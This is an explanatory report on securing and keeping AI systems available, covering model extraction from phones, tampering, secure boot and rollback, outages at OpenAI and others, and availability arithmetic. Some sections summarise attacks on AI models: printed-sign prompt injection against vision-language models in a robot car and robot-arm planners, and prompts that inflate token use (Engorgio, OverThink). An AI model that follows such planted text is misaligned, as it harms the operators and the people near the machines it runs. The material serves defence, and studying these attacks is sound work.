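Confidential computing still protects well against other customers, intruders who take over the host remotely, and administrators who never touch the hardware. It does not reliably protect against a provider willing to tamper with its own servers or an employee who can open one unobserved. Against them, the customer has to rely on locks, cameras and staff checks, and the evidence for those is again a contract and an audit report.

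Apple's defences would only partly help the insurer. Hiding which user sent a request works when millions of people share thousands of servers, but if the insurer rents two machines, an attacker knows which machines hold its data. Attestation from a second vendor and a record of approved hardware would help more, because someone who stole one attestation key could not pass off another machine as genuine with that key alone.

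Confidential computing with an established provider is probably more protection than the insurer needs for questions about policy terms. It is a reasonable choice for medical claims if an independent auditor has also checked the building's physical security. A developer protecting unreleased weights from a state intelligence agency should not rely on it, because such an agency could recruit or place someone inside the data centre.

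Attestation also cannot guarantee that the service will stay up, and it adds new ways for the service to fail. Even a legitimate firmware update by the provider changes the measurements, so the key management system will not release the key at the next restart. The insurer should therefore ask for the new measurements and approve them before the update. As on its own servers, it also needs a backup for the system that holds the keys. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and startup take, so the insurer would have to time them in its own recovery rehearsal.

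## How is a model protected on a device that an attacker can reach?

An attacker must get into a guarded building to physically tamper with a cloud server's memory. Edge devices are easier to reach. Contractors may walk past a gateway beside a pump every day, and anyone can buy a phone and take it apart at home. Someone with physical access to a device can try to copy or alter its model, feed its sensors false data or cut its connection.

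The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edge guidance is the main current document on these risks. It advises operators to sign models, encrypt each one for a single device, test them with false sensor data and install fail-safes that work without the AI. It does not explain how to build these controls or how often attackers defeat them, but researchers have tested several of the controls.

### How easily attackers copy models

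Most of the evidence comes from phones, because researchers can download apps in bulk. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) describes a study that analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app packages worked for about 49% of the models. Reading models from memory or through side channels, such as power use, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

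DeMistify, an automated tool, also finds the code needed to run a model. It produced reusable models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a similar result from 2021, in which 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected and 66% of the protected ones still allowed extraction, or about 80% altogether. These figures describe phone apps, and an industrial gateway may be better or worse protected.

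Apple's own models are also often readable. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (*Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, 2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system software, including duplicates, and found unencrypted weights in 368. Apple may not consider some of these models worth hiding, such as one that predicts battery charging.

Readable weights also help an attacker make the model produce wrong outputs. One tool converted 92.6% of 244 AI models used on phones into a form that lets an attacker calculate how each small change to an input affects the output. Attacks that used these calculations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without access to the model.

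*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) points out that an attacker can use what they learn from one device against others. If the plant encrypts the weights separately for each of its 20 gateways, a thief who extracts the weights from one gateway cannot decrypt the other 19 files but already has the model they contain.

An attacker may not have to open the device, because chips emit weak radio signals as they calculate. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used these signals to recover prompts and output from a language model with about one billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted parameters from the main AI circuits of a GPU at close range. They also detected leakage through glass from 100 centimetres away, but they call that work exploratory. At most gateways, an attacker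 who can get that close could more easily open the cabinet.

### From a key in the hardware to a signed model

The Canadian agency recommends secure boot, in which each program checks the next one before starting it. The manufacturer burns a public key, or its hash, into the chip, where nobody can change it. A small program in read-only memory uses this key to check the signature on the startup program. The startup program then checks the operating system, which checks the program that loads the model. That program checks the signed manifest covering the weights and settings. If a check fails, the device refuses to continue or starts a recovery program.

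The first key has to be in hardware because an attacker who could replace it could also replace every program that relies on it. The last check, on the model itself, is easier to overlook. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple devices verify the system software at startup, but they found no further check when a program loads a model.

To test what this allows, they jailbroke a virtual iPhone, removing Apple's restrictions. After making the protected storage writable, they changed 16 bytes in a model that decides whether to group a user's interactions or show the latest one. The change reversed the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. Restarting the device restored the original model.

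Even an attacker with full administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone could not have made this change, so the experiment does not show that Apple's models are easy to alter. It does support the Canadian advice to verify a model's signature before loading it and to keep checking its integrity afterwards. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that hashing each file at loading would have caught all their edits with little overhead.

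The signature must also cover the code that prepares the model's input. In research that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, one team inserted backdoors into the models of 54 of 116 Android apps. Another team altered only the code that resizes or rotates images. This second attack worked in 82% of 320 apps, and a hash of the model's weights would not have revealed it.

To attack someone else's phone, an attacker still has to persuade the victim to install the altered app. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phone AI security, therefore distinguishes attacks on the attacker's own device, which are often practical, from attacks on someone else's. This distinction is less reassuring for the plant, because a contractor can reach the gateway the plant relies on.

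### Encryption that works on only one device

In device-bound encryption, the chip derives a key from an internal secret number that ordinary software cannot read, then uses the key to decrypt the model's weights. If a thief copies the encrypted file to another device, that device's chip derives a different key and cannot decrypt the file. The chip can also be set to release the key only after secure boot succeeds, so that an altered operating system cannot obtain it.

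As on a server, encryption stops protecting the weights once the model is running, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that attackers can extract them from a phone's memory. It proposes running the language model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from the main operating system. Huang and colleagues report that this delayed the first token of an answer by 5–28% and slowed the later ones by 1–5%, a slowdown most users would hardly notice.

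Disguising the weights is less secure than isolating them. With DynaMO, an attacker could extract 53% of the weights instead of 99%, but the method needed 28% more memory. ArrowCloak disguises weights before sending them to the GPU and removes the effect of the disguise inside the protected area. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents a way to break ArrowCloak's disguise. Any disguise has to preserve the model's correct answers, which gives attackers information they can use.

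An operator with a valuable secret model should therefore require hardware isolation. If the plant uses an open-weight model, it can do without this isolation and concentrate on detecting changes to the model.

Binding a model to one chip also complicates repairs. If a gateway fails, a technician cannot restore service by moving its storage to a spare. The plant needs a master copy and a way to encrypt it for the replacement, even when the person who manages the keys is off duty. It can avoid this problem by encrypting a copy for each spare in advance.

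### Updates and old versions

An attacker with access to the gateway could reinstall an old, vulnerable version whose signature is still valid. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does not address this attack, but manufacturers have a standard defence. They give each release a security number, and the chip rejects any release whose number is below a stored minimum. The chip keeps that minimum in a counter that can only go up.

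The Canadian guidance also omits staged updates and automatic return to the last working version. Many devices use two storage areas for this, so that one always holds a complete working system:

1. The device downloads the new version into the spare area and checks its signature and security number.
2. It restarts from the spare area for a trial.
3. It runs recorded sensor readings through the model, compares the results with known answers and tries to contact the update server.
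4. If the trial succeeds, the device keeps the new version. If it fails or hangs, a hardware timer restarts the device from the old area.
5. The device raises the counter only after the new version has worked for a while.

The last step, raising the counter, involves a trade-off. If the device raises it too early and the new version is faulty, the device cannot return to the old one. If it waits a week, an attacker has another week to reinstall the vulnerable version. A few days is a sensible delay for routine updates. When attackers are already exploiting the old version, the operator should raise the counter at once and have technicians ready in case the new version is faulty.

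The device should also update or restore the weights, settings and surrounding code together. If a new model takes vibration readings in millimetres per second and the old code supplies them in inches per second, the predictions will be wrong.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if it passes these tests but fails in the field. Suppose a factory owner has 5,000 cameras, and a new model fails on 2% of them because of an unusual lens. A first stage of 50 randomly chosen cameras has a 64% chance of including at least one with that lens. With 150 cameras, the chance rises to 95%. The owner should also include every known hardware type in the first stage, since a random sample can miss a rare one.

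### Lost and retired devices

Overwriting the files on a retired device may leave copies behind, because flash storage moves data around internally. The Canadian agency recommends cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key so that everything encrypted with it becomes unreadable. This works only if the device encrypted its data from the beginning, using a key that can be erased rather than one burned permanently into the chip. For very sensitive models, the agency recommends physically destroying the storage.

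It recommends wiping stolen devices remotely and withdrawing their access immediately. A thief can block the wipe by keeping the device offline, but the plant can still cancel the gateway's credentials on its own servers. The plant could also program the gateway to erase its key after a month without contact. A long network failure would then disable a gateway that nobody had stolen, so this makes sense only where the secrets matter more than continuous service.

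### Deceiving cameras and other sensors

An attacker can mislead a model without touching the device by changing what its sensors detect. The first studies mostly used stickers on road signs, and they often succeeded against research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on four commercial car models without access to their software, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

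One likely reason is that the cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have passed it. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognise a stop sign, and a patch hides the sign 90% of the time. The probability that the patch hides the sign all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Keeping signs in memory also makes fake signs more effective, because a fake sign that the car recognises only 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of being recognised at least once in ten chances.

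An operator should test the whole device instead of only the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect the complete driving system.

Models that process both images and language are also vulnerable to prompt injection through printed text. *CHAI* (2025) tested printed signs on a small robot car that used GPT-4o to decide whether to stop for an obstacle. The car wrongly drove on in 4.28% of cases without the signs and in more than 80% with them.

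*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that the attack works only if the camera can read the text. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded under different conditions.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 98% |
| 3 metres away | 82% | 77% |
| 5 metres away | 36% | 21% |
| Viewed from 45° | 69% | 78% |
| Viewed from 60° | 12% | 15% |
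| At night | 95% | 88% |
| Badly blurred image | 30% | 55% |

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) compared three models on a simpler task. They placed printed notes on a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and photographed it from above. Each model had to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket, but the arm did not carry out the plans. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes presented as official instructions worked on all three models.

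These results do not show that newer models resist better. Qwen3-VL-32B is the newest of the three and did best, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than GPT-4o and did slightly worse. The language models named in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so an operator with a 2026 model would need to repeat the tests.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three simple defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking it to check its plan in a separate conversation, and masking text in the image before the model processes it. All three reduced successful attacks substantially. Masking is a poor choice for a robot that has to read labels, such as one that sorts medicines.

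Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers in their review concern inputs designed to fool a model, but none of the defence papers do. The most dependable protection against such inputs is probably a second sensor that works differently. If somebody loosens a pump's vibration sensor, a temperature sensor on the bearing can still detect that the bearing is overheating.

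### Why the safe state must not depend on the AI

Operational technology is the computing equipment that monitors or controls physical machinery, such as valves and motors. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

The principles require that every process using AI can be switched back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for this switch, such as a minimum model accuracy. They should also limit how far AI can control equipment without human approval. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.

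A model cannot be its own safety system, because the fault that makes it dangerous may also stop it from detecting the danger. If an attacker alters the solvent pump's model, it may report normal pressure while the seal is about to burst. A shutdown command sent through the same gateway could also fail. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore recommends independent protection, such as an emergency stop or a spring-return valve, which moves to its safe position when it loses power.

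Replacing the model with a simple rule is not enough if the rule runs on the same device. The Canadian agency gives the example of an attacker who changes an alarm threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. A mechanical relief valve would still open at the pressure set by its spring.

Independent protection also limits what an intruder can do through the AI system. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the model without giving the model lasting access to the network. A data diode that only lets data out would do this for the pump predictor. A model that adjusts the pump's speed needs a connection back into the control network, so a separate controller should reject any speed outside a fixed range.

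Staff are also part of the fallback, but the agencies warn that they may lose the skills needed to run equipment manually. A mechanic who has not inspected a pump by hand for two years, for example, may not recognise a failing bearing. The agencies recommend teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including what they can see and hear.

### When a device should stop and when it should carry on

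A device that loses its network connection may still be able to work safely. If an industrial plant's pump stopped whenever its connection failed, anyone who cut the network cable could shut down the plant. A failed integrity check is more serious because the model can no longer be trusted. Even then, switching the machine off may be more dangerous than running it without AI.

| Device | If it loses contact | If its model fails an integrity check |
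|---|---|---|
| Robot arm beside workers | Finish the current movement, then stop | Stop immediately |
| Pump carrying hot solvent | Continue under local control for a limited time | Shut down in a safe sequence |
| Pump cooling a furnace | Continue | Run at a fixed speed without the model |
| Delivery drone | Return or land | Land using a separate flight controller |

Neither the Canadian guidance nor the principles for operational technology specify how long a device may act without contact. The operator has to set the limit by whatever runs out first, such as the time to act on a warning or the space for logs. For example, if the pump's model detects a worn bearing 21 days before the bearing fails, and a replacement takes seven days to arrive, someone has to read the warning within 14 days. Staff should therefore visit a disconnected gateway at least every 14 days. If the gateway can store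 only ten days of logs, they should visit at least every ten days, unless the operator accepts gaps in the logs.

The pump can keep running after the limit is reached. The plant can return to regular inspections while the gateway continues to make predictions that nobody relies on. A device that moves by itself among people needs a much shorter limit, perhaps a few seconds if it depends on a remote operator to avoid collisions.

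The device also needs a reliable way to measure time. If an attacker can set its clock back each day, the device will never reach the limit, so it should count its running hours in protected hardware. The Canadian agency recommends short-lived credentials, but a gateway whose credentials expire after 24 hours may be unable to log in again after a weekend without a network. It needs a permanent key in hardware to request new credentials.

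### Devices too small for these controls

Some sensors run a model on a microcontroller, a chip with perhaps a few hundred kilobytes of memory. According to an earlier survey summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, model obfuscation and TLS, the usual encryption for network connections, are too demanding for such chips. Secure boot and hardware locks that prevent people from reading the memory remain feasible. Some microcontrollers can run TLS because they have special circuits for encryption, so a buyer should check the particular chip.

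Hashing a small model takes little compute, but the device may not have room for two versions. A chip with 256 kilobytes of storage, for example, cannot hold two 200-kilobyte models. A nearby gateway can store the last working version and send it again if an update fails. Until it arrives, the sensor should follow a simple rule stored in read-only memory, such as sounding an alarm above a fixed temperature.

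The plant should also give each sensor its own key, so that a thief who opens one sensor cannot impersonate the others. If the sensors cannot encrypt their connections, they should communicate only with the gateway, over a short cable or a separate local network. A sensor that cannot verify its own model can still be useful for raising alarms, but the plant should not let it open a valve.

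## What makes AI services unavailable?

A gateway beside the pump can keep making predictions when its network fails, but the insurer's assistant can't answer if it runs in a provider's cloud, because every answer needs the provider's model, its login and routing systems, and the network between them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes write-ups of many of its incidents, and these are some of the best public evidence on how these parts fail.

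Fourteen of these write-ups cover incidents from February to August 2026. Six incidents began with a change OpenAI made to a configuration or deployment, and four with a supplier's maintenance. In the other four, OpenAI had too little working capacity to meet demand. OpenAI does not attribute any of them to an attack. It chooses which incidents to explain, so the proportions may differ for outages in general.

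### Faulty changes and a supplier's maintenance

On the evening of 2 June, OpenAI introduced a configuration that made an internal service repeatedly connect to a shared backend component. According to OpenAI (2026), the connections used up capacity that several products relied on, and each product failed differently. Requests from developers' programs waited longer before the model started processing them, and some ChatGPT users could not log in.

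Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rejected requests with error code 429, which means that the customer has sent too many. The component that supports Codex's usage limits had stopped working properly, so Codex wrongly treated requests as over the limit. A developer who believed the error code might have slowed down a program or paid for a higher limit, but neither would have helped. Engineers restored Codex after 49 minutes by stopping these rejections while the component recovered. The other products took 2 hours and 15 minutes to recover.

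The outage on 23 July began at an infrastructure supplier to OpenAI. OpenAI says the supplier's maintenance system extended a routine job to more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere 65 minutes after the errors started. The supplier reversed the change and restored the region's network after about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

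A second wave of errors followed when the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks activated in more regions and dropped traffic. OpenAI does not explain what triggered the protection. One possible cause is traffic returning all at once after an outage, which can look like an attack. Engineers had to persuade the supplier to lift the protection for critical systems and raise its network limits.

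Two smaller incidents also came from routine changes:

| Incident in 2026 | Component that failed first | Cause | Duration of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | A shared backend component | After a configuration change, an internal service kept opening connections to it | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 23 July | A supplier's network in one region | Maintenance removed routes, and attack protection later dropped traffic | 6 hours 42 minutes |
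| 12 February | Request routing in the clusters that served most ChatGPT traffic | A deployment deleted a configuration resource | 20 minutes |
| 25 July | An internal service that retrieves user data | New routing settings did not suit the version of the service in use | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes |

On 12 February, successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, but the deployment that caused the fault also repaired it by replacing the broken copies of the service with correctly configured ones, according to OpenAI. The incident on 25 July lasted longer because a repair was undone. OpenAI reports that engineers restored the old configuration, but a bug in the deployment system kept them from properly blocking the faulty one, and an automatic deployment reinstalled it. An operator that reverses a change should therefore check which automatic jobs could reinstall it.

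Testing before release does not catch every faulty change. On 3 February, a configuration that had passed OpenAI's internal tests put an unexpected type of data into a critical part of the production system. Logins and conversations failed, and full recovery took almost three hours. OpenAI blames a difference between the test and production environments.

Supplier maintenance disrupted OpenAI's services in both February and July. On 4 February, a cloud provider took one database replica offline for scheduled maintenance, and the remaining replicas could not handle the extra load. About 18% of requests failed at the peak. OpenAI said it had since added replicas in critical regions and was improving automatic rerouting. On 19 July, maintenance removed a replica in one region, and the remaining capacity was again too small. OpenAI says its automatic failover moved too little traffic away, so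 engineers began redirecting it by hand after 38 minutes. The two incidents may have involved different databases, but a list of planned improvements still does not show customers that a weakness has been fixed.

### A working model behind a broken login

In eight of the 14 incidents, the failure affected the systems that verify users' identities. The accelerators and model weights may still work during such an outage. On 21 July, a supplier's unintended maintenance led to two restarts of a database behind OpenAI's login system. Only new logins failed. People who had already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and the restarts did not directly affect the models, according to OpenAI.

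Programs that send a stored access key are less exposed to this problem than people who sign in on a website. This may partly explain why OpenAI reported 99.94% availability over 90 days for the programming interfaces that developers use, but 99.64% for ChatGPT. Those figures equal about 78 and 467 minutes of downtime, respectively. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected them from OpenAI's status page on 4 September. If the insurer builds its assistant on such an interface and handles logins itself, a fault in ChatGPT's login page need not affect its staff, although the insurer's own login system can still fail.

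Login systems can also make an overload worse. On 20 April, a brief backend fault left OpenAI's authentication system with too little capacity, and some users received a prompt to log in again. Each new login probably added to the overload. OpenAI plans to report such faults as errors instead of sending people back to the login page.

### Overload and repeated requests

An AI service becomes overloaded when requests arrive faster than its accelerators can process them, which can happen at normal demand if capacity falls. On 10 February, paying ChatGPT users had errors for about 105 minutes because one group of servers had not regained its full capacity after an earlier reallocation. OpenAI says its remedies included rejecting some requests so that others could succeed, switching off certain automatic retries, and adding servers. Some servers borrowed from another service tier were incompatible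 and caused further errors.

Retries can keep an overload going after the original fault has gone. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. A fault halves its capacity, so 400 requests fail every second, and the programs that sent them try again one second later:

- In the first second, 900 requests arrive and 400 fail.
- In the next, 1,300 arrive and 800 fail.
- One second later, 1,700 arrive and 1,200 fail.

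After ten seconds, 4,000 requests are waiting to be retried. When full capacity returns, the service can handle only 100 requests a second beyond its normal traffic, so it needs another 40 seconds to clear them, and a ten-second fault becomes a 50-second outage. Real programs often wait longer before each retry and eventually give up, which reduces the effect. Retries added traffic in at least four of OpenAI's 14 incidents.

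A protective mechanism can cause an overload. Before the outage of 4 March, a circuit breaker, which stops part of a system to prevent further damage, had paused the software that assigns computing capacity to models. Other programs kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many copies of the models out of service. OpenAI restored them in about 30 minutes by reassigning capacity manually.

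### Requests that cost far more than others

Counting requests is a poor way to measure the load on a language model, because some requests need much more memory and computation than others. In the Llama-type model in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a request with 32,768 tokens of context needs 64 times as much cache as one with 512. Long answers also keep the accelerators busy for longer.

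On 30 July, some ChatGPT conversations failed for almost an hour and a half because they needed more processing capacity than was available. OpenAI does not describe this as an attack, and ordinary customers with long documents could have the same effect. But because some requests need more processing than others, an attacker can send a few that occupy the accelerators as much as a large number of normal requests would.

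Researchers have measured how large the difference can be:

| Study | Method | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021), *Sponge Examples* | Inputs chosen to maximise a model's energy use | 10 to 200 times the energy |
| Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* | Prompts that keep a model from ending its answer | About 2 to 13 times the output length |
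| Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), *OverThink* | Decoy puzzles in text that a reasoning model retrieves | Up to 18 times slower on one set of questions and 46 times on another |

Dong and colleagues needed access to the model's weights to construct their prompts, so the method is most relevant to operators of open-weight models. Capping answer length also limits the damage. If the insurer's assistant normally writes 300 tokens and has a limit of 1,000, a prompt that keeps it writing can make its answer only about three times as long.

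The decoy puzzles in *OverThink* are harder to notice. An attacker can plant them on a public web page, as with other prompt injections. The model works on the puzzles but still answers the user's question correctly, so someone who checks only the answers will find nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the operator pays for the extra tokens and other users wait longer. Operators should therefore record how many tokens each request uses, including hidden reasoning, and limit tokens as well as requests.

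These ratios come from particular models and settings, and the experiments did not include attempts to bring down a commercial service. An operator can measure its own ratio by comparing the processing time of a typical request with that of the slowest request its limits allow.

### Three services fail on 3 September 2026

On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all developed serious faults within about 80 minutes. Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations, and Notebookcheck lists the exact times for Claude.

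| Service | Main failure (UTC) | What the company confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that also affected "compute partners" |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error in the first period |

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok and the Memphis centre, did not name the affected compute partners or explain what failed at the centre, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). No company linked its outage to another's.

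Many people suspected, with good reason, that Claude and Grok had failed together because they shared a data centre. Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, so it was very likely one of the compute partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the data centre's capacity is equivalent to 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines. A single fault could then have stopped both Grok and Anthropic's models only if it affected something they share, such as power or a network link. Anthropic also rents capacity from other companies, so losing one site would not necessarily have disabled several of its models.

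The recorded times do not establish which service failed first. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok's failure the earliest confirmed but puts the start of Claude's errors at about 13:23, seven minutes before Grok's. Notebookcheck lists a separate 19-minute fault in one Claude model that began at 12:37. Companies may record when they noticed a fault instead of when it started, so a gap of a few minutes is weak evidence of the order of failure.

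In another version of the theory, the cause was a problem in a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's official incident history for the day. This makes the theory less likely but does not disprove it, because the history may omit smaller faults.

ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a different theory from some users of the social network X, who suggested that ChatGPT failed last because people who could not reach Claude or Grok had moved to it and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but there is little other evidence. OpenAI blamed a routing error, not a shortage of capacity. Extra traffic could have exposed such an error, but OpenAI has also had routing faults without extra traffic. OpenAI reported that on 14 July its own routing change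 sent too much traffic to too few servers.

The likely numbers of users also count against the theory. Reports of ChatGPT problems on Downdetector, a website where people report outages, peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. These figures are only a rough guide to each service's number of users, but they suggest that ChatGPT's own users far outnumber those who might have switched.

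The shared data centre is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the Claude and Grok failures, and neither theory explains ChatGPT's failure well. If the insurer had used Claude with Grok as its fallback, it would have lost both that morning. Before choosing a fallback, it should ask both providers which data centres and cloud companies they rely on.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

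Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should disable only one. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region and impaired one zone in Bahrain. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up.

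Amazon's zones are all within 100 kilometres of one another so that data can travel between them quickly (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). That distance protects against most accidents but not against a military campaign. Much of the damage from the drone strikes in the Middle East was indirect, as the strikes interrupted the power supply and water from firefighting ruined equipment. One site lost 14 racks of servers and its cooling system failed, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

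Chan's 3 March report describes the disruption as local and limited, while Christian, writing in April, calls it regional and global. The customers Christian names, including three large banks in the Emirates and the ride-hailing company Careem, support "regional" but not "global".

On 30 April, about two months after the strikes, Amazon said neither region could yet support customers' applications. Tech Newsday reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Amazon stopped charging customers there in the meantime, but waiving charges does not compensate a bank for two months without a service.

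Customers who could move to other Amazon regions recovered much faster, and Careem did so overnight. Some government agencies, banks and healthcare providers could not legally move because data residency rules require them to keep their data in the country. A hospital bound by these rules could break the law by restoring a backup abroad, so it should settle with its regulator in advance whether it may move data in an emergency. If it runs its own model, it also needs a copy of the weights outside the region and suitable accelerators to run them on.

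### Withdrawal by government order

A government can also make a model unavailable. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Customers lost the models for 19 days, which is more than the downtime a 99.9% availability target permits in 50 years.

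Technical redundancy gives little protection against such an order. Engineers have no fault to fix, and renting the same model through a second cloud would not help if the order covers both. The insurer would need a different model that it had already tested with its own prompts and documents. A model from another developer in the same country might fall under a similar order. Weights on the insurer's own servers are safer, but a government could still forbid their use.

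Many contracts excuse a provider from its availability target when the government intervenes, so a customer should check whether it can at least suspend payment or end the contract if that happens.

### Counting outages

To investigate whether AI services are failing more often, Ookla, which owns Downdetector, analysed 3.7 million reports from US users of four AI services between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It defined a "disruption day" as one on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Ookla counted 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

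This does not mean that the services became eight and a half times less reliable. A day counts once whether the trouble lasts ten minutes or ten hours. If Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, a service gaining users would pass its threshold more easily in 2026, because more people would report the same fault. People also report problems caused by their own internet connection, or blame the wrong company when several services fail together. On 3 September, Downdetector received about 500 reports for Google's Gemini, although Google announced no outage.

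Other evidence does suggest that Claude was unreliable in early 2026. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, reports that by Anthropic's own figures, its programming interface was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck found that the 90-day figure had risen to 99.5% by early September, with about 11 hours of disruption.

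Providers' status pages can be late. On 3 September, user reports rose before the official notices appeared. In June, a customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Selected Model is at capacity. Please try a different model* (2026), that an incident had begun several hours before the time on the status page. One complaint is weak evidence, but a provider that records an incident as starting later than it did will understate its downtime.

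Average availability figures can also hide outages. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors Rate on ChatGPT Agent* (2025) warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. Notebookcheck found that OpenAI listed Codex at 100% for the 90 days to 4 September, even though OpenAI's write-ups describe Codex errors on 19, 23 and 25 July. Anthropic's 99.5% covers the same 90 days, including all of the government's 19-day withdrawal. A customer who could use only one of the withdrawn models had at most 79% availability in that period.

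Counting every hour that a provider has an incident open, by contrast, overstates its downtime. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows at least one open incident during 433 of July's 744 hours, or 58%. If ChatGPT had been down for all of those hours, its availability over the 90 days would have been at most 80%. Most of these incidents must have affected only some users or products, or stayed open after the service had recovered.

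An operator can get a more useful figure by testing the service directly. If the insurer sends a policy question through its assistant every minute, it will have 129,600 results after 90 days. It should count wrong and late answers as failures, because neither the provider's uptime figure nor the number of user complaints reliably reflects them.

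## How can an AI system keep working when part of it fails?

Once the insurer has measured how often each part of its assistant fails, it can estimate how often the whole assistant will be down. It can then duplicate the least reliable parts or have something simpler take over when they fail.

### The arithmetic of availability

Suppose the gateway, the login system and the retrieval index each work 99.9% of the time, and the provider's model works 99.5% of the time. The assistant needs all four at once, so if they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

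0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.992

The assistant is therefore available about 99.2% of the time and down for about 70 hours a year, although no single part is down for more than 44. *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, calls these parts hard dependencies. A soft dependency is one whose failure the application can work around. For example, the assistant could keep answering without its log collector if it stored the logs locally for a while.

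Redundancy reduces downtime, because users of two interchangeable services lose service only when both fail. If each is down 0.4% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together for 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.0016% of the time, or about 8 minutes a year, compared with 35 hours for either one alone.

However, two providers may rent from the same cloud company or run the same serving software. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), describes a simple way to allow for common-cause failure, the beta factor model. It divides each component's downtime, Q, into a share β that affects all the components at once and a remainder that affects only one. For two components, the share of time when both are down is:

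((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, this gives:

(0.9 × 0.004)² + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.000413

That is about 3.6 hours a year, or 26 times as long as the estimate for unrelated failures. The tenth is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time per year when both services are down |
|---|---|
| None | 8 minutes |
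| 1% | 29 minutes |
| 10% | 3.6 hours |
| 27% | 9.5 hours |

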